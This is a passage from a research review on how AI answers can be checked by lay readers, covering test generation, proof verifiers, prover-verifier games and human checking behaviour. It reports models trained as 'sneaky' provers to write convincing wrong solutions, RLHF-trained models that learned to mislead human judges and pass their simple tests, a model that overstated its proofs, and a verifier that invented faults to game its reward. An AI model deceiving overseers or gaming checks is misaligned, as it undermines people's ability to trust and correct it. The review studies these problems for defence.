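Prasad and colleagues used fine-tuning in their method, UTGen. They started with correct programs and had a model introduce errors. The model then proposed inputs, and they kept those on which the correct and faulty versions gave different outputs. They took the expected output from the correct version, so the training examples didn't depend on the model's own calculation. They then had the model write out reasoning that led to each output, and trained it on the results.

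The training improved both finding an input that exposes the fault and predicting the right output. Before training, asking Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, for a test that the faulty program would fail raised the share of inputs that exposed the fault from 26% to 40%. But the share of correct expected outputs fell from 57% to 41%, because the outputs for fault-exposing inputs were harder to work out. After training, 42% of inputs exposed the fault and 58% of expected outputs were correct.

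| Model | Useful tests when only asked | Useful tests after UTGen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.4% | 34.7% |

A test is useful here if it exposes the fault and gives the right output. Even the best model's tests did both only about a third of the time. These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better, but the same trade-off between exposing faults and getting the output right may affect checks for lay readers. For example, testing a loan with two payments can reveal more errors than testing one without interest, but the correct payment is harder to work out.

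A more recent system, Test Cases Scaling, uses a reward closest to the one described above. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model in two stages. In the first, a test earns a reward if the correct program passes it. In the second, a faulty program must also fail it. The faulty programs come from the model's own recent attempts, so they change as the model improves.

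Both stages mattered. Using only the first stage encourages trivial tests, much like checking that the payment is positive. When the researchers started with the second stage, the smaller of their two models earned almost no rewards for a long time because it rarely wrote a test that met both conditions. A developer training a model to write checks for lay readers might also need to reward sound checks first and useful ones later.

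To measure the benefit, the researchers had the model write 16 programs, along with tests, for each problem in a set called TACO, and picked the program that passed the most tests. Before training, the smaller model's tests barely helped. A single attempt was right 5.6% of the time, and the program picked using the tests was right 5.8% of the time. After training, a single attempt was right 12.3% of the time, and the picked program was right 20.5% of the time.

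Xu and colleagues also proved a result that supports rewarding detections minus false alarms. Let α be the chance that the correct program fails a test. Let δ be the chance that a test exposes a wrong program while passing the correct one, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. If the tests are independent and δ is greater than α, the chance of selecting a wrong program from N candidates with K tests is at most

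(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

The guarantee depends on the gap between the two rates. With 16 candidates and a gap of 0.3, it takes 127 tests to bring this limit below 5%. A computer can run that many in moments, but a lay reader will do one or two checks at most, so each check has to be much better than a typical software test.

A similar method can work where there is no single right answer. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write rubrics for emotional support conversations, first on examples and then with rewards. The reward was higher when a rubric scored the response people preferred above the other one. This is like rewarding a check for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it relies on people's preferences, which may not favour the more accurate answer.

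### Models trained to examine mathematics

In 2025, models were still poor at finding mistakes in worked solutions. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar asked six models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions (*LLMs cannot spot math errors*, 2025). On school-level word problems, GPT-4o found it 54% of the time, and 64% of the time when it also had the correct solution. On harder problems, the figures were 39% and 44%. Whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it could find the mistake.

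These results are out of date. They come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and developers have since trained models specifically to examine solutions.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes a proof and then an analysis of the proof's faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that without training for honest analysis, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded honest analysis, with the proof counting for 76% of the reward and the analysis for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails receives 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect receives nothing.

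The researchers also had to stop the verifier from reporting faults that didn't exist. At first they rewarded it only for giving a proof the right score, so it could give a bad proof a low score for imaginary reasons and still get the full reward. They then added another model to judge whether the reported faults were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. Checks for lay readers could have the same problem, because a check can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, as the £300,000 limit does.

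DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who marked its proofs. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

OSVerify (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they are real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* presents the system, which is designed for mathematicians who receive more AI-written proofs than they can read. A proposer examines the whole solution, then smaller and smaller pieces of it, and lists everything that might be wrong. A validator then takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if the validator confirms at least one such error.

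The split works because judging a specific error is easier than finding one. On a set of research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 at separating serious faults from the rest when it judged whole solutions, and 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The researchers trained the validator on correct solutions, in which every suspected serious error must be a false alarm, and on wrong solutions paired with a reference answer. An untrained validator that could see the reference answer judged each suspected error in the wrong solutions five times. The researchers kept the error as a real one if the validator judged it serious at least three times, and otherwise discarded it.

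A simpler method has a model judge each whole solution 16 times and counts the votes. At the same low false-alarm rate, OSVerify sent 46% fewer wrong solutions to human reviewers on average than this method did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. The table shows how many of every 100 wrong solutions would still reach a reviewer if the system could reject at most 5% of correct ones.

| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
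|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (university competition) | 62 | 30 | 10 |
| FirstProof (research) | 64 | 42 | 38 |

These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the same solutions on which they measured the results. But they also deliberately used fairly weak models. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions held after corrections.

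Current models are therefore much better at finding errors than Srivatsa and colleagues' results suggest, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Yang and Wang's earlier study also supports this conclusion. Apart from one model whose responses mostly objected to having to calculate by hand, the models rejected 279 impossible problems and correctly named the flaw in 275 of them.

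OSVerify's split could also help lay readers check answers. The model could name a likely mistake and explain how to rule it out, rather than asking the reader to look for mistakes. For example, it could write, "I assumed a 25-year term. Does your offer say 25 years?" A borrower can answer that in seconds, and it would catch the error in answer (C) if the model stated the 30 years it had used. But so far, the evidence that specific errors are easier to judge comes from models examining proofs, not from people checking everyday answers.

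## Training a model against a weaker checker

The reward in the previous section tests a model's checks against wrong answers that a developer collected in advance. A prover-verifier game also trains a model to write the wrong answers. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to problems, and a weaker one, the verifier, judges whether they are right. Sometimes the prover's task is to write a wrong solution that the verifier will accept. The games described here use whole solutions, not sanity checks, but the problem is closely related.

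### Completeness and soundness

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s. A verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, define a valid proof system by the two properties that program checkers also need:

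- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε₂, whatever the prover does.

The error rates ε₁ and ε₂ must add up to less than 1. This rules out a verifier that ignores the prover and tosses a coin, since it would be wrong half the time in both cases.

The first error rate is much like a false-alarm rate. Soundness is stricter than a high detection rate, because it covers mistakes designed to get past the check as well as those a model happens to make. For example, a borrower who rejects any payment of £1,500 or more will catch answer (A), £10,000, but a prover that had learned this rule would give a wrong payment below £1,500.

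In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues turned interactive proofs into a game between neural networks. The prover sends one message arguing that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and the verifier decides whether to accept it. Anil's team tested the game only on small models and simple problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of it to train language models on school mathematics. Legibility here means how easily a person or a weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct.

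### A round of training

The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier was much smaller. The researchers used word problems with known answers and kept separate sets for the two models. Each round went as follows:

1. Collect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. Train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
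3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prompt tells it to be either helpful, which means writing a right solution that scores well, or sneaky, which means writing a wrong solution that scores well.
4. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's examples and start the next round.

Each round started with both models in their original state, so only the verifier's set of examples changed from one round to the next.

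The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution suits the prover's role. Let V′ be the score minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem, all written in the same role. The reward is

- V′ if the score is above average and the solution suits the role;
- −V′ if the score is above average but the solution doesn't suit the role;
- −1 if the score is average or below.

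For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, and for one that scores below average, this gives:

| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses more for a right solution with a low score than for this wrong solution with a high one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put the score first. They tried a reward that put the role first, but the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that even a very small model could tell them apart. They suspect that a verifier trained on such solutions learns to recognise the style rather than the mistakes.

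### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways within the same solution. Late in training, its text was largely unintelligible, though it still ended with the right answer. Something similar happens in current models. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses an algebraic shorthand it invented to plan its moves in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games.

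In the main human study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell whether the original prover's solutions were correct, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the prover trained only for right answers. The drop was largest on problems that this prover could not reliably solve, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

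Over successive rounds of the game, by contrast, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did as well as they had with the original prover, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the original. But it solved fewer than the prover trained only for right answers, about 60% compared with 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

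The sneaky prover also improved, and its mistakes became harder to find. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Every other step is correct. Someone reading quickly could easily miss the bad division, but a substitution check exposes it, because three gallons already cover 1,200 square feet.

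The contractors seemed to get worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on, but the researchers warn that this result may be flawed. It comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their accuracy. The main study left out the sneaky solutions, so it shows that people got better at spotting a helpful model's mistakes, but not whether a model trained to mislead could fool them.

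The contractors also differed from lay readers in that they mainly lacked time, since most adults could solve these problems themselves in a few minutes. A lay reader with a mortgage question lacks the knowledge to work out the answer, and more time may not help.

### Verifiers that were too small or too large

The verifier's size mattered, but the game worked similarly with verifiers whose initial training used from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's.

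When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The prover filled its solution with phrases about "useful notations" and gave the father's age as "385 dollars" instead of 45. A verifier this small may be unable to judge the solutions.

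Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't get better at rejecting sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that training might have worked with both verifier sizes under better settings.

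### Avoiding the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver to get right answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working as a solution that is easier to check, without changing the solver's answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it sees the true answer and writes a convincing case for a different one.

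They used small, old models: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion for the verifier. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the results were:

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly fell. The 22.3% figure probably makes the older game look worse than it is, because Kim and Lee used different models and a different training method from Kirchner and colleagues, and their prover could not work through the problem before writing its solution. They say this may be another main cause of the legibility tax.

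It is less clear that the translations are easier to check, because no human readers took part. In one published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps and answers 126. A reader might well prefer the sneaky solution, because its answer matches its last line.

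The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which here were 43% of the total. Ideally, its text would make these answers look doubtful. When the solver is wrong, Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for high scores, but it also deducts a flat 2 points for any score that is average or below. With four attempts per problem, the penalty for an above-average score is always less than 2 points, so the reward still encourages the translator to make wrong answers look good.

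Jiao and colleagues tried to avoid the tax in another way, without a verifier model. Two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, write each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which copy writes each word. Training rewards right answers but changes only one copy, the "senior", so the senior has to write reasoning that the unchanged "junior" can continue.

Working alone, the senior solved 54.9% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, and a model trained in the usual way solved 55.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. When each model took turns with the junior, the senior's team solved 54.7% and the other team 52.4%. The junior could also predict the senior's words slightly better. But as Jiao and colleagues acknowledge, a successful handover doesn't prove that the junior understood the reasoning. The junior might have corrected a mistake or partly solved the problem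 by itself.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the games designed by Anil and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues, only the prover sends messages, and the verifier judges them. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, because of this restriction, the best strategies in Anil and colleagues' game may not form a valid proof system even when one exists. They designed a game in which the two models exchange several messages and the aim is to do well in the worst case instead of on average.

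They tested it on short programs, half of which contained a small planted bug. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o mini the verifier. After training, the verifier's accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone. Part of this gap came from how they had trained the lone verifier. When they sometimes replaced the verifiers' guesses with the true answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while those that talked to provers changed little. This change also made every version less likely to fail repeatedly on the same program.

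A person could question a model in the same way. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this would be reliable. In their setup, a reader does a series of small checks, rejects the answer if any fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. A check can give the wrong result, and the reader can make mistakes too.

Suppose each check catches a wrong answer half the time and the reader makes a mistake on 2% of checks. A wrong answer then passes one check at most 52% of the time, and a right answer passes at least 98% of the time.

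| Checks | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 2 | 27% | 96% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be better than one large one if the small ones are much easier to do, even though they raise more false alarms. In their example, five rounds of Freivalds' test meet the error targets under their assumptions about effort, but multiplying the two tables again doesn't. They did not measure effort or mistakes in real people.

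The figures above also assume that each check has a known chance of catching a wrong answer, however the model replies. Choosing what to check at random can provide this, but the chance may be small. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one at random finds the error only 5% of the time. Questions that only ask the model to clarify something don't count as evidence.

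### When training rewards approval

Prover-verifier games need problems with known answers. In another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the preferred kinds of output more likely. This rewards answers for looking right to people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a wrong answer can look right.

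The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with programming experience had 10 minutes to judge a program, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers paid the judges more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

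Two of the rewards came from models of human preferences. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train such a model. In a pilot, people typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
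|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval of wrong answers isn't due to a different set of questions. For programming, the share of wrong answers that people detected fell from about 70% to 52%.

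People put in at least as much effort as before. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so people relied more on their tests.

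In the reading task, the trained model became better at inventing evidence and defending wrong answers consistently. This task may exaggerate the problem, because the model may sometimes have had to argue without seeing the whole passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the standard version of the model, Llama 2, can read only 4,096 at once.

The programming result is more relevant to sanity checks, because a simple test is very similar to a sanity check. It suggests that developers shouldn't reward an answer just for passing the checks that readers will use. A model rewarded for giving mortgage payments between £833 and £1,500 could learn to say £1,200 every time. Its answers would all pass the bounds check, so the check would no longer help readers spot a wrong answer.

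Rewarding correct answers avoids much of this. When Wen and colleagues did so, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. Retraining the verifier may not be enough. Kirchner and colleagues tried a game that rewarded the model only for the score the verifier gave it, and they retrained the verifier after each round. The verifier became somewhat harder to mislead, but people's accuracy didn't improve significantly. This result also comes from the flawed pilot.

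### Playing the game with sanity checks

To adapt the game to sanity checks, a developer would have the prover write an answer and a short check instead of a full solution. The verifier would carry out the check and decide whether to accept the answer. The helpful prover would earn a reward when the verifier accepts a right answer, and the sneaky prover when it accepts a wrong one.

The sneaky prover would probably soon discover sham checks and checks that repeat the answer's mistake. For answer (B), it could present its original calculation as the check. A verifier with a calculator would find no error in the arithmetic, so the verifier also has to judge whether the check could have failed.

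A reward based on a fixed list of wrong answers doesn't test the checks as hard, because the prover can't design a check around a particular mistake. A verifier can learn from thousands of examples that a certain kind of check is worthless, but a reader may be seeing that kind for the first time and needs to be taught the same lesson. The developer could turn what the verifier learns into a simple rule for readers, such as "the expected number must come from your own paperwork or from something you already know".

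The verifier should also have information that the prover lacks, as real readers often do. In the mortgage example, the verifier could have the loan offer, which states the 25-year term and the two-year fixed rate, while the prover is given only the user's question. The helpful prover could then earn rewards by telling the reader to look up the term or the date the rate ends. Without the offer, the verifier could not catch answers (C) and (D).

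Kim and Lee's division of labour would let the solver stay accurate while another model learns to write checks. But their translator receives the solver's working, and the check-writer should work out the expected result without it, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the model could use the same skill to mislead people. Kirchner and colleagues used one model as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with different prompts. A developer who planned to release the helpful prover would do better to train the sneaky one as a separate model and keep it private.

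### Small models as stand-ins for lay readers

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so a small model usually has to take the reader's place. The best evidence that this can work comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model against a small verifier and found, to their surprise, that their contractors could judge its solutions more easily afterwards.

*LACIE*, by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, also reports an encouraging result, from training a model to sound only as sure as it should. A second model played a listener who didn't know the answer to a trivia question and decided whether to accept the first model's answer from how confident it sounded. Training treated a wrong answer that the listener accepted as the worst outcome. The researchers then tested the result on five people, counting only questions whose answers those people didn't know. Before training,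 people accepted 32 wrong answers out of 79 responses. Afterwards they accepted 17 out of 78, and the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The study is small and concerns tone rather than ways to check an answer.

It also shows that models' prior knowledge is a problem when they stand in for lay readers. The researchers told the listener to ignore its prior knowledge, but it did not do so reliably, so they had to delete the answer from the text before the listener saw it. This wouldn't work for sanity checks, because the reader needs the answer in order to check it. A small model that can apply the mortgage formula might reject £1,500 for that reason alone, and the prover would get credit for a check that would not have helped a borrower.

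In other ways, a small model is less capable than a non-expert. It has no rent or monthly pay of its own to compare a payment with, and it may make arithmetic mistakes that a person with a calculator wouldn't. A prover trained against it might leave out a good check because the small model can't do the arithmetic.

Models and people also differ in how much text they can handle. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models by giving part of each one's reasoning to two small, weaker models and measuring how often they could finish the problem. The more accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, although the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, for example, was the most accurate but ranked second to last for helpfulness.

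The second most helpful model, OpenReasoning-32B, wrote an average of 5,716 tokens per problem, more than eight times as many as the briefest model. Small models may benefit from this much detail, but few people would read it all to check one answer. A developer who chose checks only by how well a small model could use them might end up with checks that are too long for most people to read.

Jiao and colleagues would like to pair their senior model with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but they say that good enough ones don't yet exist for general language tasks. A checker's agreement with people also isn't sufficient. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, yet training on it taught the model to exploit the judges' habit of using simple tests.

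A developer could make the stand-in more realistic by measuring how often real readers make mistakes on each kind of step and having a program make mistakes at the same rate. If readers get 3% of calculator steps wrong, for example, they will complete a ten-step check without a mistake 74% of the time and a two-step check 94% of the time. The shorter check would then earn a higher reward unless the longer one caught many more errors.

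## What non-experts notice and check on their own

If an AI answer doesn't include a way to check it, readers have to notice for themselves that something looks wrong. The most direct evidence on how often they do comes from an experiment with calculators.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to give students wrong results. Their first study had 240 undergraduates in Louisiana, half of whom used the faulty calculator for six problems. On two of these, it added 15% to the result. It showed 60 instead of 52 for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and $648 instead of $563.83 for the price of one credit hour when 12 cost $6,766.

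The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the whole calculation or gave the right answer despite what the calculator displayed. Among students who used the calculator, only 21% did either on the age problem, and 7% on the tuition problem. Only four of the 120 students mentioned suspicion in their final feedback.

A quick check would have exposed both errors. The age must end in 2 because 4 − 2 = 2. Twelve credit hours at $600 would cost $7,200, so one hour must cost less than $600.

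In the second study, with 120 students in Texas, the researchers raised the error to 120%. The grandmother was now 114 years old and a credit hour cost about $1,240. The third study repeated this with 122 students and offered a prize for good performance.

| Study | Error | Suspicious on the age problem | Suspicious on the tuition problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20 of 94 (21%) | 8 of 109 (7%) |
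| 2 | 120% | 53 of 87 (61%) | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| 3 | 120%, with a prize | 53 of 96 (55%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |

The percentages for Study 3 in this table are calculated from the counts and differ from those printed in the paper, which are 52.21% and 38.30%. The second printed figure matches 36 out of 94, the result for a different problem, so it may be a copying mistake. Either way, students were more suspicious on the age problem than on the tuition problem.

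Students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies. Everyday wording made no clear difference in Study 1, but it helped in the other two. Comparing the studies, LaCour and colleagues found that the bigger error raised suspicion mainly among students who saw the problems in everyday words. An answer of 114 may look plausible to a student who sees only "1,994 minus 1,942", but a student who reads that a woman was born in 1942 can see without doing arithmetic that she couldn't be 114 in 1994.

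Two other changes did not help. In Study 1, some students had to wait four seconds for each result, which might have prompted them to estimate it themselves, but they were no more suspicious. In Study 3, 12 of the top 15% of performers won a $5 gift card. Students in that study did better on the numeracy tests than those in the earlier studies, perhaps because the prize made them try harder, but they were not significantly more suspicious than those in Study 2.

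An error of 15% would turn the correct mortgage payment of £1,169 into £1,345, and an error of 120% would turn it into £2,572. Answers (B) (28% too high) and (C) (8% too low) are much closer to the smaller error. If borrowers behave like these students, most would accept both. The comparison is rough, because people may trust a chatbot less than a calculator, but the students could have solved these problems on paper, and most borrowers could not work out a mortgage payment.

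### What people say they do and what they do

In surveys, people describe themselves as fairly careful with AI output. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked those familiar with generative AI whether, why and how they check its output. Of the 890 people who gave valid replies, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources. People answered in their own words, so others may do this without having mentioned it.

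Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who do this may skip the check when errors are hard to spot. The calculator experiment suggests this would happen often, since most students saw nothing odd in a 15% error.

Someone who checks answers "at least sometimes" might check only one in 50. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies from real chatbot conversations, all to answers that contained something checkable. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those replies.

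This figure leaves out people who looked the answer up elsewhere, but it counts questions such as "Are you sure?", where the user only asks the same model to judge its own answer. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, so the sample may not be typical.

How often users questioned answers also varied between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed at least about 71% of the answers. A developer therefore can't assume that every user looks critically at about a quarter of the answers.

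Students' checking habits can change as they use AI more. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, surveyed about 100 engineering students at the start and end of a course. The share who used AI for the course at least weekly rose from 37% to 51%. The number who described only minimal or occasional checking rose from 5 to 12, but the number who solved the problem again themselves also rose, from 25 to 30. The students reported their own habits, and language models sorted their answers into categories. Lay readers, by definition, can't check an answer by solving the problem again.

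Working in a group may make people check less. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), another study based on students' own reports, 33% of responses for team assignments described no checking, 25 percentage points more than for individual ones. One possible reason is that each student expects somebody else to check.

People who notice a problem don't always check the answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on invented facts from AI advisers such as a company's customer service chatbot. They distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. People can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in their main table covered reliance, but only six covered checking and two covered suspicion.

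One of the 18, by Liu and colleagues, recorded what 77 people did while working with a model that gave them some false information. The people who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task carefully. Some hesitated over the false information and then accepted it.

### How many adults could do each check

Even people who want to check an answer may find the arithmetic too hard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tests the numeracy of adults aged 16 to 65. The results of the latest round, in the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, give these averages across the participating member countries:

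| Numeracy level | Share of adults | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.6% | Solve one-step problems with whole numbers |
| 1 | 16.3% | Use decimals and common percentages in one or two steps, if the task is clearly set out |
| 2 | 30.6% | Carry out several steps and judge simple claims |
| 3 | 30.6% | Solve problems with several conditions and more formal notation |
| 4 and 5 | 13.9% | Plan their own solutions to unfamiliar problems and use formal mathematics |

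Countries differ widely. The share of adults at Level 1 or below runs from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile.

The OECD did not test sanity checks, but its descriptions allow a rough guess at who could do each one for the mortgage:

| Check | What the reader has to do | Likely level | Adults at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Take 5% of £200,000, divide by 12 and compare with the payment | 1 | 91% |
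| Units | Follow the word "per" through a line of working | 2 | 75% |
| Simple case | Follow £100 through two monthly payments, with instructions | 2 | 75% |
| Limiting case | Put a very long term into the formula | 4 | 14% |
| Substitution, ready-made spreadsheet | Type in the loan, rate, term and payment, and read the final balance | 1 | 91% |
| Substitution, own spreadsheet | Write the formulas and copy them down 300 rows | 3 | 45% |

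The share of adults who can do a given check therefore depends on how much of it the model prepares, and can range from fewer than half to almost all. Choosing a test case that would reveal an error is probably harder than anything in the table.

The last column is also optimistic, because people at a level don't get every task at that level right. According to the OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, someone in the middle of Level 2 would succeed at about 67% of Level 2 tasks. In the OECD's example for literacy, which uses the same kind of scale, the chance of success is 95% on a task 50 points easier, the width of one level. A check should therefore probably be one level below the reader's own if the reader is to do it correctly about 95% of the time. By that standard, the units check would suit only the 45% of adults at Level 3 or above.

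Less numerate readers are more likely to make mistakes when checking an answer, and in the calculator experiment they were also less likely to notice an error. They stand to benefit most from checks that need little arithmetic.

### When checking is worth the effort

Many people in Kelley and colleagues' survey gave sensible reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for unimportant tasks, and others felt that checking would waste the time they had saved. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

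Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong AI answers partly by choice, weighing the effort of engaging with the task against what they gain from getting it right. The researchers tested this with mazes and a simulated AI whose suggested answers were sometimes wrong.

On harder mazes, people used the AI's explanations more, and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its suggestions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a bonus for doing the task well. In a further experiment, people gave up some of their pay for an AI whose explanations took less effort to understand.

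The same reasoning applies to a mortgage. Suppose a borrower values their time at £15 an hour, or 25p a minute, and the model is right 99% of the time. A bounds check takes two minutes, which costs 50p, and catches half of all errors. If acting on a wrong answer would cost the borrower £100, the check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × £100 = 50p on average, so it breaks even. If the error would cost £1,000, the check saves £5 on average and is clearly worthwhile.

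Building a spreadsheet takes 15 minutes, or £3.75 of the borrower's time. Even if it caught every error, it would save only £1 on average when £100 is at stake, but £10 when £1,000 is. With a model that is right only 90% of the time, these savings would be ten times as large. As models improve, only quick checks and checks on expensive decisions remain worth the effort.

The effect of the bonus in the maze study seems to conflict with the calculator experiment, where a prize made no difference. One likely reason is that the prize was small, about 50 cents per student on average. Another is that the students with the calculator had no check in front of them. A reward can make people more willing to use a check they have been given, but it doesn't help them notice that an ordinary-looking number is wrong. The cost-benefit account therefore explains why people skip a check better than it explains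 why they fail to think of one.

### Making people think first

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an answer, for example by asking for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing functions.

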